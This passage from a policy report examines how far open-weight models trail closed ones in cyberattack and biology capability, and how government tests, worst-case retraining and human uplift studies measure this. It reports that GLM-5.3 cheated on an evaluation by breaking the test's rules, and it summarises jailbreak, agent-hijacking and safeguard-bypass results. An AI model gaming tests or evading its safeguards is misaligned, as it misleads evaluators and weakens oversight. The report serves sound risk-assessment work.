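The measured gap also depends on the length of the task. On UK AISI's short tasks, V4 Pro was five months behind. In the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. A long attack requires a model to follow a plan and recover from mistakes, and one weak step can end the run. UK AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular cyber skill or because they lost track of the plan, and it has far fewer long tests than short ones. The larger gap on the long task is still more relevant to a government worried about attacks that need no human operator.

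Token budgets can change results by a similar amount. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates the length of task, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours after a rerun of the failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens. As with tools, giving the larger budget only to the closed model would exaggerate the gap. UK AISI checked for part of this problem by raising its limit on the short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. AISI did not try to improve the open-weight models' performance in other ways, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

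The measured gap also varies by a month or two depending on the dates chosen. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) puts GLM-5.3 in the same class as Claude Mythos Preview at building complete exploits without human help. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights until August 28 (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The gap from Anthropic's announcement on April 7 is 4.2 months to Z.ai's announcement and 4.7 months to the release of the weights. Counting from Anthropic's first internal use on February 24, the gap to the release of the weights is 6.1 months. Training dates would better show how far one developer's know-how trails another's, but outsiders rarely know them.

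A shorter gap in months does not necessarily mean that open-weight models are closer in ability. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *m* months, and an open-weight model is *g* months behind, then the best closed models can complete tasks 2^(*g*/*m*) times as long. The middle of UK AISI's 2025 range was eight months, and in November 2025 the institute estimated that the doubling time was also eight months, so closed models could complete tasks twice as long. With the middle of the 2026 range, five and a half months, and the later doubling time of 4.7 months, they could complete tasks about 2.3 times as long. This is a rough calculation from midpoints, but it suggests that the gap in months may have shrunk mainly because closed models were improving faster.

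### GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview

In June 2026, the cyber gap briefly appeared to have almost closed. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), a news story based on Wall Street Journal reporting, reported that security researchers had found GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so if the models were equal, the gap was 2.3 months.

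Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, limited the headline's claim to targeted tests of vulnerability detection, in which a model looks for flaws in code. Much of the evidence came from the security company Semgrep, which found that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on some of its tests. Researchers also found that both models could match Mythos at finding bugs with additional prompting. Because Opus 4.8 was an ordinary commercial model, a test on which it equals Mythos does not capture what led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

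Anthropic's main concern was Mythos Preview's ability to write working exploits. Epoch AI warns against confusing this with the ability to find flaws. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an exploit it can build from each. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, with margins of error of about one point. On capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%.

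Later models show the same split between finding flaws and exploiting them. The figures below come from several evaluators, so small differences mean little. Z.ai reported the GLM scores, eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the Mythos 5 scores, and the Mythos Preview scores come from Anthropic and CAISI.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) |
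|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 157 | – |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | – | 247 |

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 has no measurable gap with any closed model in the table. But the three best models are within two points of one another, so the test may no longer distinguish between them. On the exploit tests, GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview and far behind Mythos 5.

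The two-hour ExploitGym result may also explain why estimates for GLM-5.3 differ. In Anthropic's tests from May, summarised in jixiaxue 知识库's *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026), Opus 4.6 had only 15 successes. If Z.ai counted successes in the same way, GLM-5.3 falls between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the best closed models of February and April. The gap is then 4.7 months if measured from Mythos Preview, the first closed model to reach GLM-5.3's level, or 6.7 months if measured from Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.3 had clearly overtaken. The longer gap is about the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

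The June reports described a real result on one skill, but it was a mistake to treat that result as the gap for cyberattack in general. An official who relied on the reports would have concluded that open-weight models with Mythos-level exploit skills were already public, when they were still more than two months away.

### What could shorten the gap

American officials mention distillation more than any other cause. To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can cost far less than developing the same behaviour independently. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party states that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Axios'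 *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry, a company, suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

Estimating how many months distillation saves is much harder, because outsiders see only the finished model, and a model trained independently on similar problems may give similar answers. Distillation requires access to the stronger model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but Z.ai still reached a similar level at building exploits within five months. This suggests Z.ai did not need to copy Mythos Preview directly, though the outputs of other closed models may have helped.

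Post-training can also narrow the gap. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to this stage, in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Z.ai's score on ExploitBench more than doubled in ten weeks with the same base model. The model card describes the cyber skills as emergent and faster to develop than the company expected, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had deliberately added cyber training data and practice environments. Post-training suits exploit-writing because a computer can automatically check whether an attack worked. A developer with a good base model can therefore close much of the gap in one skill between two releases, with little outward sign beforehand.

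More efficient training methods help followers too. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 arithmetic operations to train V4 Pro and that OpenAI used nearly seven times as many for GPT-5, the model that CAISI found comparable to V4 Pro. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even a much smaller ratio would mean that a follower can match an older frontier model with a fraction of the computation used to train it.

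The gap would also close immediately if someone stole and published a leading closed model's weights, or if a leading developer published its best model. A thief who kept the weights secret would gain the capability without changing the gap for everyone else. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before the closed GPT-5, and gpt-oss-120b scored 9 points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. That difference reflected OpenAI's choice of which model to publish, and it could choose differently next time.

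US policy could also shorten the gap deliberately. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver frontier open-weight models that meet performance and safety criteria. He also wants closed developers to consider selling American open-weight developers the right to distil their models. Both measures would make more capable open models available sooner, but more of the publishers would be subject to US law.

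### What could lengthen it

Limited computing power is the most obvious constraint on how quickly open models can catch up. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, while most leading open-weight developers are Chinese. If the next large gains require much bigger training runs, those developers may take longer to match them. But GLM-5.3 made large gains in cyber skills without a new base model, so large gains may not always require such runs.

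Closed developers can also lengthen the gap by restricting access, because followers cannot distil a model they cannot query. In June 2026, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after officials in the Trump administration raised security concerns. However, such restrictions can make the measured gap look shorter than the actual gap. Evaluators who work from public results leave out models that developers keep private, so they compare open-weight models with an outdated closed frontier. Epoch AI gives this as a second reason its estimate may be too low.

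Open-weight developers may also delay or restrict access to their models. KIberblick reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such a restriction could widen the gap between publicly available closed and open models by much more than two weeks, while the gap between US and Chinese developers stayed the same.

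### How well a past gap predicts the next release

Mythos Preview provides one test of UK AISI's range of four to seven months as a forecast, though the institute cautioned that it was not one. The range implied that open weights at Mythos Preview's level would come out between early August and early November 2026. GLM-5.3's weights came out on August 28.

Two other forecasts were less accurate. The average gap for most of 2025 was around eight months, which pointed to December. According to jixiaxue 知识库, Anthropic predicted in May that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, which meant November at the earliest. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, judged that such a model arrived about three months after the prediction.

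This is a single case, and whether the four-to-seven-month range held depends partly on what counts as a match. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in how people see the risks of open weights. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but this is a weaker claim than saying it equals Mythos Preview. On the two-hour ExploitGym test, GLM-5.3 managed two-thirds as many attacks as Mythos Preview.

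The House committees concluded from the same events that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main evidence is that GLM-5.3 came about five months after Mythos Preview. That is only one month short of six, and evaluators disagree about GLM-5.3 by more than a month, so the interval does not show that the pattern has changed. The committees are right, though, that six months was never a safe assumption.

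The past average suggests that open weights will probably follow a closed model within months, rather than weeks or years, but it can't predict the month. The estimates rest on a handful of leading open-weight models, many from the same few companies, and one round of post-training can change the gap for a particular skill. In July 2026, for example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found a new open-weight model well below the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, and GLM-5.3 came out the following month. The range of recent gaps for the same skill is a better basis for a forecast than a general average, and evaluators need to recalculate it after each major release.

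No comparable range exists yet for biological weapons. UK AISI warns against inferring other capabilities from its cyber results. The general indexes include science questions, on which open-weight models are already close to closed ones. But scores on such questions are weak evidence of how much any model, open or closed, could help with a weapon.

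## Capability tests on open-weight models themselves

Tests of an open-weight model measure what it can do, while tests of closed models only let a government forecast this. The forecast can be off by months or miss a particular skill. Testers can also retrain a copy of the open-weight model to see how dangerous it becomes, which they cannot learn from a closed model's score. However, most outside testers get the weights on the same day as everyone else, so they cannot test the model before its release.

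### When testing can happen

The developer can test a model before anyone else. It has the finished weights, can do anything to them that an attacker might do later, and can still decide not to release them. But it has a commercial interest in a reassuring result and may keep a worrying one private. Because the US pre-release review reportedly leaves out open-weight models, the developer may be the only one to test an American open-weight model before release.

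Outsiders can test a model before its weights are published if the developer first offers it through its own service. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 for 11 days in July 2026. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, gave selected partners access and published the weights two weeks later. The reporters Baptista and Chen quote an analyst who thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. While a model is available only through the developer's service, a government can test roughly what a customer could use, but it cannot retrain the model and may be unable to switch off the developer's filters.

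Once the weights are public, anyone can modify and retrain the model, so testers can be as thorough as their resources allow. But by then it is too late to stop the release. Before release, outside testers can run only limited tests unless the developer shares the weights with them early.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained private copies to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cyberattack. The biology copy came out roughly level with the company's closed o3 model. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with open-weight models that people could already download, which is the comparison that bears on marginal risk:

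| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against existing open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on making a biological weapon | No clear difference from Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 or Qwen3 Thinking |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly better than all three |
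| SecureBio's tests, on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser |

The retrained copy still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, although OpenAI had trained it specifically on that skill.

The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its score on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cyber task, so the training had no refusals to remove. Many of its failures also came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, which have little to do with security.

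An attacker could try to compensate by repeating each attempt. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. They think a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws might accept that many attempts, because failures on its own machines wouldn't alert anyone. On a live network, hundreds of failures would probably expose the attacker.

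OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish. The retrained copies did no better overall than o3, which the company had judged below its High level in both fields. They also added little to what open-weight models already offered. Wallace and colleagues caution that developers need to check the absolute level of danger as well as the increase.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and so compared a worst-case version of gpt-oss with rivals more or less as released. Exaggeration is the safer error when deciding whether to publish a model. The comparison with o3, however, may understate what a better-equipped attacker could get out of gpt-oss. OpenAI used simple tools, had no real undiscovered software flaws in its training examples, and did not try to restore the biology material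 it had filtered out earlier.

The margin in biology was also thin. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had taken precautions with ChatGPT agent, which was also about level with o3 on most of SecureBio's tests. It did not take them with the open-weight model, even though it could not withdraw that model after release, as it could ChatGPT agent. The two decisions are not necessarily inconsistent, because ChatGPT agent was clearly better at gathering many sources.

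The study was a leading indicator for OpenAI, which could have withheld the weights. But OpenAI published the study in the same month as the weights, so a government that relied on the paper had essentially no lead time.

### Kimi K3: a government test before the weights were public

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its cyber skills on July 23. Moonshot released the weights four days later, on July 27, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

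The two institutes used ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, and The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack. The average ExploitBench score for the leading US models comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
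| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the most capable models, and Shen's headline made the same point. Officials can use that comparison to judge how the US and China are doing against each other. To judge the marginal risk of publishing Kimi K3's weights, it is better to compare it with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattack as of June. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

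Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes therefore judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it network access. UK AISI had concluded much the same about Claude Mythos Preview in April.

One success in ten attempts is an imprecise measurement, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once. Retries can also be cheap. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

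UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 was narrower than usual. They ran only selected tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, and could not retrain it. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably did not lower the scores much. UK AISI planned to run its standard set of tests after the weights were released.

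If a developer hosts a model for *h* days before releasing its weights, and testers need *d* days to produce a result, the lead time is *h* − *d*. For Kimi K3 that was 11 − 7 = 4 days, which would have been too short for almost any restriction. Even a faster test would not have helped much, because the lead time could not exceed the 11-day hosting period. Moonshot is also based in Beijing, where neither government has authority over it. The result was more useful as a warning to defenders than as grounds for a restriction.

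### Government tests after release

Governments have published most of their test results after the weights were released. The table shows the number of days from release to publication. The last entry is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues date to September 17.

| Model | Weights public | Result published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 |
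| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 125 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 8, 2026 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | −4 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 28, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 20 |

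The figure for GLM-5.2 may be too low. CAISI dated its report July 8, but the text gives the company's market value as of July 17, so CAISI either revised the report or published it at least 31 days after the weights were released. Other governments can take longer. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation of GLM-5.3's exploit capabilities on October 30, 63 days after the weights were released, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

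In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by a third party.

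The jailbreak and hijacking results matter much more to a company choosing a model for its own products than to a decision about publishing weights, because someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals without a jailbreak. The evaluation also had a political purpose. It answered a White House instruction to assess Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the scores wrong, but the agency designed the study to compare national industries, not to decide whether a model was safe to release.

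CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks in cyber, software, science and mathematics, and called it a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two cyber tests disagreed about how it compared with open-weight models already available:

| Cyber test | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench: exploiting known flaws in web applications | 50.5% | 36.7% | 42.2% | 65.6% |
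| Cybench: capture-the-flag challenges | 40.0% | 40.0% | 49.5% | 73.5% |

Kimi K2 Thinking appeared to advance the open-weight frontier in cyberattack capability on CVE-Bench, but on Cybench it scored well below a model that had been public for three months. A threshold based on marginal risk would therefore need to specify the test as well as the size of the increase.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two whose questions were not public. It ran the model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published science scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. The only cyber benchmark was a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of them. This was enough to place the model well behind the leading American ones, but it was weak evidence of the most harm that someone could do with the weights.

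CAISI's results have been arriving faster, but 20 days is still too late for the model in question.

### Why tests of a model as released understate the danger

Refusals can hide a model's ability, and the gpt-oss study contains an extreme example. The version that OpenAI released scored zero on long written questions about making a biological weapon because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to stop refusing and to be better at biology scored above the human experts' baseline of 20%.

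The size of this error depends on how often the model refuses. In cyber tests, refusals are often rare or easy to get round. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, UK AISI asked again. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten exploit-building tasks, so refusals probably did not lower its exploit score much. Biology is different, because developers concentrate many of their refusals there. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and describes the safeguard results as only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

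GLM-5.3's safeguards gave little protection even against someone who didn't modify the weights. Fasano and colleagues, at the rival company Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

Removing refusals only exposes abilities the model already has. Further training can add new ones, but the evidence on how much is mixed. OpenAI barely improved gpt-oss's cyber skills by retraining it. Z.ai, however, more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 while keeping the same base model. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (noze.it, 2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement attributing every gain to post-training. A group with Z.ai's skill, data and computing power could perhaps have achieved something similar from GLM-5.2's public weights, but few outside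 groups have those resources. Still, CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 as released was a poor guide to what a very capable developer could build on the same base model ten weeks later.

Part of the difference may be that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on general computer tasks and had less left to gain, which Wallace and colleagues give as one reason for their result. Z.ai may also have spent far more than OpenAI assumed its attacker would. The reliability of a worst-case result depends on the tester's assumption about who the attacker is.

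Moonshot's next model makes this problem harder. In October 2026 the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish its weights by November 4. It had removed cyber material from the model's training but kept its general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid pushing the frontier of cyberattack capability with open weights. This could well keep hacking skills from people who use the model as released. But a model with strong general coding skills and little cyber training may gain a lot from further training, so a low cyber score on the released version would be weak evidence of safety. Testers would have to train the model on cyber material and measure how much it improves and how much the training costs.

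### Judging what a capable actor could extract

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) turn this concern into a rule in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November by Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation. They accept an assessment of a closed model as the developer runs it, with its filters and monitoring. For an open-weight model, they want developers to assess the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract through further training.

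Their argument for such a demanding standard starts with four kinds of user. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams can modify it more deeply, and a few actors have resources comparable to the original developer's. Publication gives all of them the weights at once. Ordinary users don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and post the modified copy for everyone.

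This is convincing for refusals, since people already share large numbers of modified models, but less so for new skills that are expensive to train. A state agency that spends millions of dollars training a model to write exploits would presumably keep it private. Many people also could not run the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Tse and colleagues themselves expect the misuse risk from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

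A government would therefore learn more by testing a model both with its refusals removed and after costly further training than by running only one of these tests. The model without refusals is roughly what ordinary criminals can soon obtain. The result after further training would include an estimate of what that training cost.

Tse and colleagues note that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour. They recommend that testers modify the weights as an attacker would, and that auditors get full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. They describe the results as tighter upper bounds, but that is too optimistic. If a tester retrains a model and finds little improvement, someone with better data or methods may still succeed, so a worst-case test can prove that a model is dangerous far more easily than it can prove that it is safe.

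The framework also recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. This makes sense if testers measured the model as released. If they measured a retrained copy, lowering the threshold by the full amount would count the effect of retraining twice. A smaller reduction would still be justified, because nobody can monitor the users of open weights or cut them off.

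Tse and colleagues' framework recommends the most intensive testing when a release exceeds the best closed models and only lighter measures when it is well below them. This would have worked badly for Kimi K3, which was well below the best closed models in cyberattack but was stronger than GLM-5.2 and had completed a simulated network attack. For marginal risk, the level of testing should depend at least as much on the models people can already download as on the best closed ones.

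Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice because security partners evaluated the model before access widened and the weights were released last. This gave the partners time with the model, but its safeguards still did not hold up in Anthropic's tests. A staged release also cannot restrict a model once its weights are public. Z.ai planned to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, but it could enforce that limit only on its own service.

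### When high scores overstate the danger

A model can also score well on tests without being able to do comparable harm, for example by cheating. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 got some of its correct answers in one evaluation by breaking the rules of the test (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular also found that the model could carry out multistage attacks in a separate evaluation, so cheating does not explain all of its ability. To prevent a similar problem with gpt-oss, OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking challenges, and it saw no cheating through the browser.

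Testers can catch much of this by reading what the model did instead of only counting correct answers. They still have to judge each case, because a model that breaks out of the intended task to steal an answer has not shown the skill being tested but may have shown another that matters to an attacker.

A model can also succeed on a benchmark without producing a usable attack. ExploitBench gives partial credit for early steps such as reproducing a crash, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without building any exploit that ran code of its choice.

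Simulated networks leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and its designers built in a path to the target, which a real network may not have. Kimi K3's single success is therefore evidence about what it can do against poorly defended networks, and governments should not take it as a sign that the model could break into a bank.

In biology, only tests with people can show whether a novice could follow a high-scoring model's advice at a laboratory bench.

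Capability tests can understate some of a model's skills and overstate others. Refusals may hide its knowledge of biology, while public capture-the-flag challenges may exaggerate its hacking skills. These errors affect different decisions, so officials can't assume they will cancel out. Better elicitation reduces understatement, and more realistic tests reduce overstatement.

### When this signal is leading and when it lags

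A direct test of a model is a leading indicator for that model if the result arrives before the weights are public. To support a restriction, the result must also reach someone who can delay the release while there is still time. A developer's own test can easily meet these conditions, but the developer has to act on the result. The government test of Kimi K3 was a leading indicator, but the result reached no one who could delay the release and left too little time for a delay. CAISI's tests of already-public models were lagging indicators.

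Recent gaps between hosted access and the release of weights have been shorter than CAISI's usual turnaround. Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after hosted access began, and Z.ai allowed two weeks for GLM-5.3. CAISI has taken at least 20 days to publish results for models it downloaded, apart from an uncertain figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The true difference may be smaller, because publication takes longer than testing and officials could act on a draft. But a government that wanted a thorough test before release would probably have to get developers to wait several weeks and hand over the weights so that testers could retrain the model.

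A test that comes too late for one model may still give early warning about what people build from it. GLM-5.3's weights appeared 73 days after GLM-5.2's. If testers had spent the first three weeks seeing how far further training could raise GLM-5.2's exploit skills, a worrying result would have come 52 days before GLM-5.3 was public. A government institute probably could not have matched in three weeks what Z.ai's engineers did in ten, but even a partial gain would have shown officials that further training could raise GLM-5.2's modest score.

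Late tests also supply the baseline for judging the next release, so testers should put as much effort into retraining the older model as the new one. If they compare a worst-case version of the new model with an unmodified copy of the old one, as OpenAI did because it lacked capacity, they will overestimate what the new release adds, which may lead to restrictions that bring little benefit.

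## Uplift studies with human participants

Uplift is how much better people do at a hazardous task, or at a harmless stand-in for one, when a model helps them. Studies with volunteers can measure it directly, but the most realistic ones take many months to produce public results. So far, volunteer studies have found that models help novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer and perhaps only slightly in the laboratory.

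### How a study works

A typical study has four steps:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about. In biology, these are usually novices.
2. They assign each person at random to one of two groups. One group has a model and the internet, and the other, the control group, has only the internet. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled.
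3. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. Graders then score the work without knowing which group it came from.
4. The researchers report the difference or the ratio between the groups, with a range of values that fit the data.

The choice of measure affects how large the uplift appears. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed without a model and 30 of 100 succeed with one. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the success rate with the model is 1.5 times as high. Some researchers instead report an odds ratio, which compares the number of successes per failure in each group. Here it is (30/70) ÷ (20/80), or about 1.7. Anyone who reads an odds ratio as a ratio of success rates will overestimate the uplift.

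Uplift is hardest to detect when few people succeed even with help. Suppose 2% of novices can complete a difficult procedure without a model and 4% can with one. In a trial with 100 people per group, researchers should expect two successes without the model and four with it. But if the model made no difference and 2% succeeded in both groups, the model group would still lead by two or more successes by chance in about a fifth of such trials.

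A standard formula gives the rough number of people needed in each group. If *p*₀ is the success rate without the model and *p*₁ the rate with it, then

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 2% and 4%, *n* is about 1,140. For 20% and 40%, which is also a doubling, about 80 people per group would be enough.

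Researchers often measure something more common than full success, such as the quality of a written plan, so that they need fewer participants. They then have to show that better plans would lead to more successful attacks.

### Trials in which people write plans

Early trials found little evidence of uplift. The think tank RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a model from summer 2023 and the rest with only the internet. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In January 2024, OpenAI reported on a trial of 100 biologists and students. Those who used GPT-4 did slightly better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

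Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, found a much larger effect. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
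| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable. It thought that a ratio of 5, or a gain of 80 percentage points, would add significant risk. But the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, or 75 points higher, and no model could have reached either of those levels in this trial. Opus 4's ratio was just under 2.8, which Anthropic judged too close to rule out danger.

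The groups were also too small to give a precise ratio. If the two averages lay at opposite ends of their margins, the uplift from Opus 4 could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. That range runs from a level Anthropic found acceptable to one it thought would add significant risk. The ratio of 2.5 compares marks for written plans, not the likelihood of carrying out an attack, and every participant's plan had critical failures.

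Anthropic ran more trials before it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one, people wrote virology protocols. They averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial online summary of the system card. Another page of the summary, *Section 2*, gives 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and adds that nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.5 had fewer failures than Opus 4.6 even though it is older and presumably no better, so a difference of one failure may be noise. The improvement with Mythos Preview is larger, but it is hard to know how much of it is real.

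Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, was far larger, with 527 people planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most had taken at least one college course in the relevant science but had no degree in it. One group had a model from the start, another never had one, and a third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Amazon counted uplift as material only if the model significantly improved both the plans made with it from the start and the revised ones, by at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

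Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the radiological plans in a repeat test did not meet it. In biology, experts rated the instructions in 19% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level, but the plans showed no material uplift. Because the rule is strict, the model may still have helped a little. The trial also had no group that revised its plans without a model, so the second comparison combines the model's help with the benefit of an extra day. That would tend to exaggerate uplift, so it probably does not explain why Amazon found no material uplift in biology.

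Anthropic found a large effect in biology and Amazon did not, but it is hard to say why. They tested different models, used different marking schemes and set different rules for what counted. Amazon's control group may also have been better prepared.

### Biology problems on a computer

The largest gains come from tasks that people can complete entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task, and those given models could use several at once and compare their answers. Overall, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

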